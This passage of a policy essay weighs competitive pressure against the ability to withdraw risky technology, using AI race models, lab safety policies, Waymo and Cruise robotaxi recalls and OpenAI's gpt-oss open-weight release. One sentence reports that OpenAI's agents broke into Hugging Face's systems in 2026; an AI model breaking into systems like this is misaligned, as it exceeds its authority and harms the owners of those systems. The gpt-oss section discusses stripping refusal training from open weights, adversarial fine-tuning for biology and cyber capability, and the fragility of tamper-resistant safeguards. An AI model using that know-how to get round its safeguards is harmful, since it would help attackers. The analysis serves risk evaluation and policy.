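In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), competitors can make their systems more dangerous in order to launch sooner. The firms discussed so far could launch early, but they didn't have this option. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and R, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures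 the enmity between them.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by R. Winning rather than letting another team win is worth its safety level times e. Against this, the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and would then face the extra risk. The gain and the cost balance when

safety level = R / (e × n),

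or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity lower the safety level. A larger R raises it, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by cutting precautions.

If R is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
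| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader who sees a competitor close behind must cut precautions to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between two teams with full information reduces the risk from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams.

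"Racing to the Precipice" suggested in 2013 that real teams were in effect ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now sell their models and publish test results, so the lower rows of the table probably describe them better. The model fits poorly in other respects. Its race has one winner, nobody can stop a system after launch, and there are no customers to refuse a dangerous product. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which is more plausible for months of testing than for a kill switch that engineers build alongside the product. The percentages are illustrative, and the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

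### Competitors in company safety policies

Two leading developers have made some of their safety promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for models whose dangerous capabilities the company grades as High or Critical. OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", "publicly acknowledge" it, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", with evidence to support that claim.

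OpenAI's reason is that a careless release by another developer raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If ChatGPT refuses to help someone with a cyberattack, that person could use the other developer's model instead. This is a fair point if that model is equally useful to attackers, but releasing a second unguarded model can still cause harm that the first did not, for instance if the second is better at finding flaws in software.

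Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause, and The Decoder noted that the framework followed reports of much shorter safety reviews at OpenAI. The promise to stay more protective than the other developer offers limited reassurance, because the least careful competitor sets the minimum and can lower it again. The requirement not to raise overall risk is a stronger check, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement. The clause also covers harms that are especially hard to repair, because one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability is that its harms are "instantaneous or irremediable". In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

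Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its promises more. Its earlier policy implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, promises delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in strategically important fields.

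In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second case, there is "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same argument. Anthropic will then delay until it meets or exceeds their "overall risk reduction posture". In a third clause, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, though it "will not necessarily delay" to do so.

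In terms of the example, Anthropic promises to wait when s is close to zero, either because nobody else has such a system or because everyone else is being careful too. None of these clauses requires Anthropic to delay if several firms are level and one of them is careless, which is when the pressure to launch is greatest. Anthropic justifies this as a collective action problem, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

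In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that it had put its existing safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. Its example is the highest security standard in a report by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers and which RAND calls "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise that standard, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, since a company can pause without being able to stop state hackers.

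Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. But they prefer the new policy on balance, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they would rather it admitted this. The old policy already had an escape clause, which by the policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

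Their case for honesty is persuasive, but Anthropic's argument has another weakness. Any developer that considers itself more careful than the others could make the same argument, and if all of them did, none would wait. Anthropic has since offered some reassurance by stating in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the clauses don't cover, though this doesn't oblige it to pause.

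### When competition rewards caution

Competition can also favour a careful firm if customers care about being able to stop. GovTech and Dayos, the two Singaporean organisations that limit what their AI tools may do, have a reason to prefer suppliers whose products allow such limits.

Suppose a quarter of customers refuse any system they can't withdraw. For the firm that bears half the harm, the value of irreversible deployment then falls from 10 to 7.5, and the firm will pay up to 5.5 for the ability to stop. That is close to the 6 that the ability is worth to society. Making the firm liable for all the harm would remove the difference. But some customers mainly want a supplier that will never cut off their service, so the firm gains trust from reversibility only if it also provides a fallback.

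There is some evidence that safeguards spread between competitors. Anthropic hoped that its original 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Some also followed Anthropic in using classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. This shows that competitors will copy a precaution they can afford, but a written framework costs much less than a delayed launch.

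Anthropic's finances suggest that an AI company can be moderately cautious and still survive commercially. It activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 and later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors may have been paying for its models' capabilities, though, so the funding doesn't show that caution attracted them.

### What a shared rule would change

A rule that binds every firm removes the penalty for waiting. If all three firms in the earlier example must wait, each gets about 2.7 instead of the 1.3 from a race, and the total rises from 4 to 8. If the rule instead requires them to be able to stop, they can all launch at once and share 10, minus the cost of complying.

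The cost of rollback and fallback systems can make a shared rule worse for firms than an unregulated race. If the three firms together spend 3 on these systems, they keep 7 of the 10. If each firm has to spend 3 on its own, they keep only 1 in total, which is less than the 4 from an unregulated race. A shared rule therefore works better if firms can also share tools and standards.

Firms that bear only half the harm would not agree to the best rule by themselves. Each of the three firms gets about 3.3 from racing but only 2.7 from waiting together, so they would oppose a shared waiting period. They would accept a duty to be able to stop, which is worth about 4.3 to each before costs, but together they would pay at most 3 for it. If they were liable for all the harm, they would pay up to 6. Liability alone would not make them wait, since the three firms in the original race bore all the harm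 and launched anyway.

The rule must also cover the firms that could take the market. If a foreign developer is exempt from a waiting period and would capture more than half of the later gain, s again exceeds one half, and the firms that obey would do better without the rule. An exemption matters less when the rule requires only an off switch. If firms can build the switch without delaying their launch, they lose customers to the exempt developer only if the added cost makes their products less attractive.

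## Robotaxis: staged permits, recalls and the cost of delay in lives

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. A faulty one can injure people, but human drivers injure people too, so a rule that keeps safer robotaxis off the road also leads to injuries. Researchers have tried to count the people harmed in each way, which is unusual for an AI system. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors.

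### How California grants and withdraws permission

California has a staged release for self-driving cars, in which regulators decide when the next stage begins. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing on public roads with a safety driver who can take over, another for testing with nobody at the wheel, and a deployment permit for offering the cars to the public. A company that wants to run a taxi service also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

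The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety. A suspension has no fixed length, and the company must apply to get the permit back. A suspension may return the company to an earlier stage rather than stop its testing entirely. When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, Cruise could still test with safety drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023).

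Since April 2026, rules have also let the DMV restrict part of a service, as Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) describes. For example, it can bar a fleet from freeways but leave it on city streets.

### What RAND expected waiting to cost

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND published *The Enemy of Good*, a study of how safe self-driving cars should be before people can buy them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios for the United States.

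| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting therefore leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly people would buy the cars, how quickly the cars would improve and how much travel would increase. In most scenarios, an early launch saved more lives in the short term, and waiting never saved more in the long term.

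The first cars would save very few of these lives. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had driven 1% of the miles, they would have saved about 37 of those people. Far more would be saved decades later, because an early launch brings forward the date when most people travel in much safer cars. Kalra and Groves also assume that the cars improve faster when they drive more miles, and they thought rapid improvement without widespread use was implausible.

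Their comparison assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers on the day they go on sale. This is like setting the probability of safety to 1 in the two-period example, which makes the ability to stop worthless. A real regulator can't be sure, and Kalra and Groves acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to establish how safe a car was before wide use. In *Driving to Safety*, an earlier RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries.

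Kalra also warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry, and suggested that the right launch date probably lay between the two extremes. The numbers are best read as the consequences of chosen assumptions. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, the model doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and stated that this had no influence on the work.)

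### What the crash data show

Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the year RAND's early scenario begins. Its driverless cars covered only 74,000 miles there that year. Waymo did not sell the cars and kept control of the whole fleet.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made the best independent comparison so far in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The study is a preprint submitted to a journal, so peer review may still change it. They compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles that were serious enough to report to the police, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

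Robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped bumper to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report worse crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read 736 incident reports from all operators and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These judgments are subjective, though they counted doubtful cases against the robotaxis.

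The results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure is based on very few crashes.

Some of the reduction in injuries has little to do with better driving. The car was empty in nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes, so no one inside could be hurt. Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty between passengers, which a per-mile comparison doesn't count. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi can beat it without driving as well as a careful person.

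The study also cannot answer RAND's question, which was about deaths. Companies reported no fatal crashes of these vehicles in the period. But human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles, so a count of zero is very weak evidence either way.

The main peer-reviewed study is Waymo's own. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and matched the human figures to the vehicle types, road types and places where Waymo operated. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. In its latest update, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, or 841 fewer than it would expect from human drivers.

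Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but the independent study reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Together they are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on city streets. They don't show that the cars are safer on freeways, because Waymo compares them with human driving on surface streets and Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways.

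This also casts doubt on one of RAND's assumptions. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and all of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 add up to less than 0.01% of that. If its cars really have 80% fewer injury crashes, a company can make a car much safer than human drivers, at least on the streets it has chosen, without selling it to millions of people. Waymo still needed to drive on real roads to do this, so the record supports a staged release better than either a mass launch of slightly safer cars or a long wait off the road.

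### Cruise

On 10 August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission gave Waymo and Cruise full access to San Francisco. Mission Local's *Cruise robotaxis grounded by DMV* (2023) reports that eight days later the DMV ordered Cruise to halve its driverless fleet in the city. A group of Cruise cars had stalled and blocked traffic, and a fire engine had hit another Cruise car, injuring the passenger.

On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and pinned her underneath. Its software detected a collision and tried to pull over, which was supposed to make the situation safer, but dragged her about 20 feet at 7 miles an hour. An automatic stopping procedure can therefore itself cause harm, and a developer has to test it as carefully as the rest of the system.

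The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It accused the company of initially withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging, and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the complete video several times on 3 October. The company first planned to keep operating in other states, but ended all driverless operations by the end of the month. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds to a collision. TechCrunch reported that in 2024 General Motors abandoned Cruise's robotaxis and turned to self-driving technology for privately owned cars.

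Cruise could stop its fleet and replace its software within weeks, and the DMV had told it how to reapply for its permits. But a software update couldn't reverse the pedestrian's multiple traumatic injuries, and the company didn't recover its standing. Teoh and colleagues say this crash and a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber test car were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. That may put too much weight on one collision, since General Motors left the robotaxi business more than a year later and also had to consider the cost of continuing. The case still fits Kalra's warning about a backlash, though the damage fell mainly on Cruise. The suspension didn't apply to Waymo, which kept growing.

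### Waymo's recalls

Robotaxi recalls are usually carried out by remote software update rather than in a garage. Because Waymo owns its cars and can update them this way, it can fix every car before filing a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. In 2025 it recalled 1,212 vehicles after minor crashes with obstacles in the road. Its recalls since then have been for faults that it repaired with varying success.

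| Fault and date of recall | Vehicles | Immediate measure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | None to the whole service | New software on all cars by 17 November, but more incidents in January |
| Entering flooded roads, April 2026 | 3,791 | Weather and map restrictions on the day of the incident | Still in development in mid-May |
| Entering freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | No freeway driving from May | New software in July, but more incidents by November |
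| Entering closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Still in development at the end of November |
| Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Repaired before the recall | New software |

The school-bus fault came from an update that reached most cars in mid-September 2025, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could now treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while children might still be crossing.

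The first known case of a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped school bus was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction. All the cars had it by 17 November, 18 days after that decision and 56 days after the first known case. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reported that the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passings, including one while a student was still in the road.

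A rollback might have stopped the violations sooner than Waymo's new software, though it would also have removed any improvements in the faulty release. The district asked for a simpler measure, which was for Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that they would obey the law (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The request looks reasonable in hindsight, because the correction didn't end the problem. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents with Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026.

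Waymo restricted its service more quickly after a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that every affected car had new restrictions the same day. Cars still entered flooded streets in parts of Georgia and Texas, so Waymo paused service there in May.

The freeway fault took longest to fix. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled its fleet in June, after its cars had entered closed construction zones at least 13 times. It updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's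 freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every other market. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November in its recall filing, and three more on 9 November. None of these incidents caused a collision or injury.

Waymo could therefore take its cars off a type of road almost immediately, but correcting the software took weeks or months and sometimes failed. A reversibility requirement that covered only quick repairs would not account for this difference. The more dependable safeguard was the power to withdraw the cars from the roads where they failed and keep them off until there was evidence that the repair worked.

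### Whether the permits slowed the safer operator

Waymo started its public service in San Francisco two years after Phoenix. Arizona has no series of permits comparable to California's. Some of the gap may be due to California's rules, and some to the difficulty of driving in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless mileage in the city then rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 82 million miles in the Bay Area and 92 million in Phoenix, so any early delay hasn't left California far behind.

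The figures from Teoh and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many more injury crashes a delay would have led to. Human drivers would have had about 0.1 injury crashes over the distance that Waymo covered in San Francisco in 2022, so even a perfect robotaxi could not have prevented more than that. In 2024 Waymo prevented about 12 injury crashes. By 2026 it estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days across all its cities. At that rate, halting the whole service for six months would have led to about 23 more. These estimates probably overstate the number of crashes prevented, because they assume that people would otherwise have driven the same miles.

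Holding back a pilot therefore sacrifices far fewer benefits than stopping a large service that works. RAND's argument complicates this, because if delaying the pilot by a year pushes back every later stage by a year, society eventually loses a year of benefits at full scale. The benefits lost to the permits thus depend on whether Waymo would have been ready to expand sooner without them. Its repeated trouble with school buses and construction zones suggests that it wouldn't always have been.

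California's freeway ban is easier to justify. It left the city service running, where the evidence of safety is strongest, and stopped freeway rides, which lack comparable evidence. Its clearest cost is commercial. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told The New York Times that airport trips are "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock". A full suspension would have cost Waymo more and probably led to more injuries on city streets.

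### What rivalry did to disclosure and pace

Cruise and Waymo were competing in the same city in 2023, and each had reason to fear that bad news about itself would help the other. That may have influenced how Cruise handled the video, though the dispute with the DMV doesn't establish a motive. The dispute shows that staged permits depend on honest reporting, because the DMV can't decide whether a company should move to the next stage or go back one if it sees only part of what went wrong.

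Cruise also published too little about its mileage for anyone to calculate a comparable crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 38 reportable crashes of its driverless cars in 2023, compared with 16 for Waymo, but these counts don't show which company was safer per mile. They judged the robotaxi to be the likely main contributor in 22% of Cruise's reportable driverless crashes and 16% of Waymo's, a small difference based on few cases.

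Competition can encourage a company with a good record to disclose it. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and uses the results to promote its service. A rival with a worse record has no such incentive, and neither does a newcomer that doesn't yet know how it compares. Even mandatory crash reports are incomplete, since nearly all contain redactions and some conceal the entire description of the crash.

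The evidence on whether commercial pressure makes robotaxi companies move too fast is mixed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo leads the market while Tesla and Amazon's Zoox try to catch up, and federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after it launched in Austin. Waymo returned to freeways about two months after pausing, and in August 2026 it expanded its service area in California, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Its software failed again within four months. Commercial pressure could plausibly explain the early return, but overconfidence in the repair would explain it equally well. In November, Waymo stopped freeway rides in states where no regulator had ordered it to. After what happened to Cruise, a company with a large service to protect has good commercial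 reasons to be careful.

Teoh and colleagues want all operators to report their mileage by month and place, separately for cars with and without a driver. If regulators required this, a company could no longer benefit from making a poor safety record hard to calculate, and the DMV could compare a newcomer's record with its rivals' before letting it expand.

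## OpenAI's open-weight models of 2025: a release that cannot be withdrawn

Waymo could take its cars off the freeways quickly because it controlled them all. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that kind of control. OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, after postponing the release twice.

### From plan to publication

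In early 2025 a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing model weights. In a reply that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", though not all his colleagues agreed and it was not their top priority. As Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, the company had published no open model since GPT-2. (Goldman dates GPT-2 to 2020, but OpenAI published it in 2019.)

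OpenAI planned to release the model in June 2025. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*, Altman postponed it that month because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", which was not a safety reason. On 11 July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and he didn't know how long they would take. Gizmodo quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, as saying that the model "can't be deprecated".

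Competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in the week of the second postponement, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Alibaba followed with Qwen3 Thinking on 25 July, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI published its models about three weeks later than Altman had planned in July.

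The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

### What publication takes away

If someone finds a month after launch that a model gives useful help with a serious crime, a developer that hosts the model on its own computers can respond in several ways. Publishing the model's weights removes or weakens those options.

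| Power | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look for misuse in users' requests | Nobody can monitor private copies, but companies that host the model can monitor their own customers |
| Patching | The developer can correct the model or add a filter for everyone | The developer can publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it |
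| Suspension | The developer can ban a user or end the service | The developer can delete its download page, but existing copies keep working |
| Rollback | The developer can restore an earlier version for everyone | Users can return to an earlier version, but the developer can't make them |

The powers in the right-hand column still help with accidents. A business that rents gpt-oss from a cloud company will probably install a correction, and the cloud company can cut off a customer who misuses the model. But a determined criminal is the person most likely to run a private copy. The training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests goes with it, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

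OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that after release it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access, and that businesses may need to build their own protections around the models. By publishing the weights, OpenAI gave up the option to stop later, so it had to learn about the models' risks before release.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open models had usually tested the release version and reported how often it refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers can train a published model further. Before release, they took the role of an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

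OpenAI researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and did not release either. To judge the absolute risk, they compared the copies with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already rated below "High" under its Preparedness Framework. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To judge how much risk releasing gpt-oss would add, they compared the biology copy with three models that were already public: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

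| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest | About 3 points worse on professional-level hacking challenges |
| Compared with open models | About equal or slightly better on most tests, clearly better on one | Not compared |
| Main weakness | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Managing time and tools over a long task |

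The extra training substantially improved performance in biology but did not reliably improve it in cybersecurity. No model could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without help. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests and found that the copy retrained for biology performed similarly to o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained copies were below "High".

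Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it is. They also underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, because they used little training data and simple tools, and a real attacker could improve on both.

An attacker with a private copy of the weights may also be able to retry without anyone noticing. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts against a live system could expose the attacker, but someone searching public code for flaws could make them unobserved.

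The most serious limit is that the test used the training methods of 2025, while the weights will remain available as methods improve. In 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported that *GLM-5.3* has the same base as GLM-5.2, which it had published two months earlier, but more than doubles its results on tests of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai writes that this ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai has more expertise and computing power than the attacker OpenAI imagined, but the case shows how much further training can add to a model within months.

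### What the reviewers could and couldn't check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review its method. The three made 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR (2025), and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's, but METR's table adds up to eight.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, which seems short for a release that nobody can reverse. OpenAI did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

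METR's main unresolved concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set biology thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them. This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests that METR considered. The judgement that o3 was below "High" therefore relied heavily on the fourth test, which involves finding errors in laboratory procedures, and the judgement about gpt-oss relied partly on the comparison with o3. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how close either model came to "High".

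The review also left out richer actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result, which a criminal could download.

### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI based its case for publishing partly on *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other technology. If a criminal can download an equally useful model elsewhere, withholding one more doesn't prevent much. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company couldn't intervene after publication.

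The case for publishing gpt-oss became stronger during the postponement, partly because competitors published their models first. SecureBio had found that the retrained copy of gpt-oss generally outperformed DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out before OpenAI had finished, and their performance was close enough for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

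If other open models would cause nine tenths of the harm anyway, a harmful release in the two-period example adds a loss of 3 per period instead of 30. Irreversible deployment is then worth 14.8 (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 6), well above the 8 from waiting.

But if criminals can use other models instead, so can everyone else. If those models also provide nine tenths of the benefits, irreversible deployment is worth 0.4 (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6) and waiting is worth 0.8, so waiting is still better, as in the original example. Marginal risk is thus an argument for release only if the model adds proportionally more to the benefits than to the harms.

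OpenAI could make that case, since gpt-oss is cheap to run. OpenAI reports that the larger model nearly matches o3 on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and suggests that open models could be especially useful in global health, where money and privacy can be obstacles. But cheap models also help attackers, and Wallace and colleagues say they didn't measure how easy the models are to run and retrain.

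The argument has a further weakness when every developer uses it. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at 100 points on some scale, the best open model scores 80, and each developer considers an advance of 3 points too small to matter. After seven such releases the best open model scores 101, although no developer has taken a step it considers significant, and nobody can withdraw the released models. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. They are right, but this requires a published limit that applies whatever competitors have done. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so outsiders cannot check whether it has such a fixed limit.

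### The benefits, and the American position in 2024

Open weights have advantages over a hosted service, several of which AISI lists. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer, and a company can adapt it to a specialised task. Researchers can study the weights directly, including for safety work. The developer also cannot change or retire a copy that someone depends on, so these customers want some of the same loss of developer control that worries regulators.

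Others argue from competition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that many companies can host the same open model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing. The institute says developers who want open weights now mostly start with Chinese models, so it wants American developers to release capable open models on a regular schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. In return, the developers would get legal protection when they cooperate on security.

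Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

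In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the American president on telecommunications policy, weighed similar arguments in a report on open weights. It considered marginal risk and found too little evidence to justify restricting the models then available. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This reasonably kept options open for future models, but a later restriction could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. The policy therefore works only if monitoring detects a danger before a dangerous model is public.

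### Safeguards meant to last after release

Some of the conflict would disappear if developers could build protections that survive attempts to remove them. Researchers have tried training models to resist tampering, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) showed that such protections can look much more durable than they are, because small changes to the test can defeat them.

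Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small models. The models resisted extensive later training on such material and kept their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the method gives less protection once a model can search the web.

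OpenAI also filtered out hazardous material when it trained gpt-oss, and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biological ability between gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction. This shows that a moderate reduction may achieve little. It doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because reducing biology data is not the same as removing the dangerous part. AISI judged in 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, although several together could reduce the risk.

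### How far open models lag behind

If no safeguard lasts, a developer can still keep its weights private. How long this helps depends on when someone else publishes an equally capable model.

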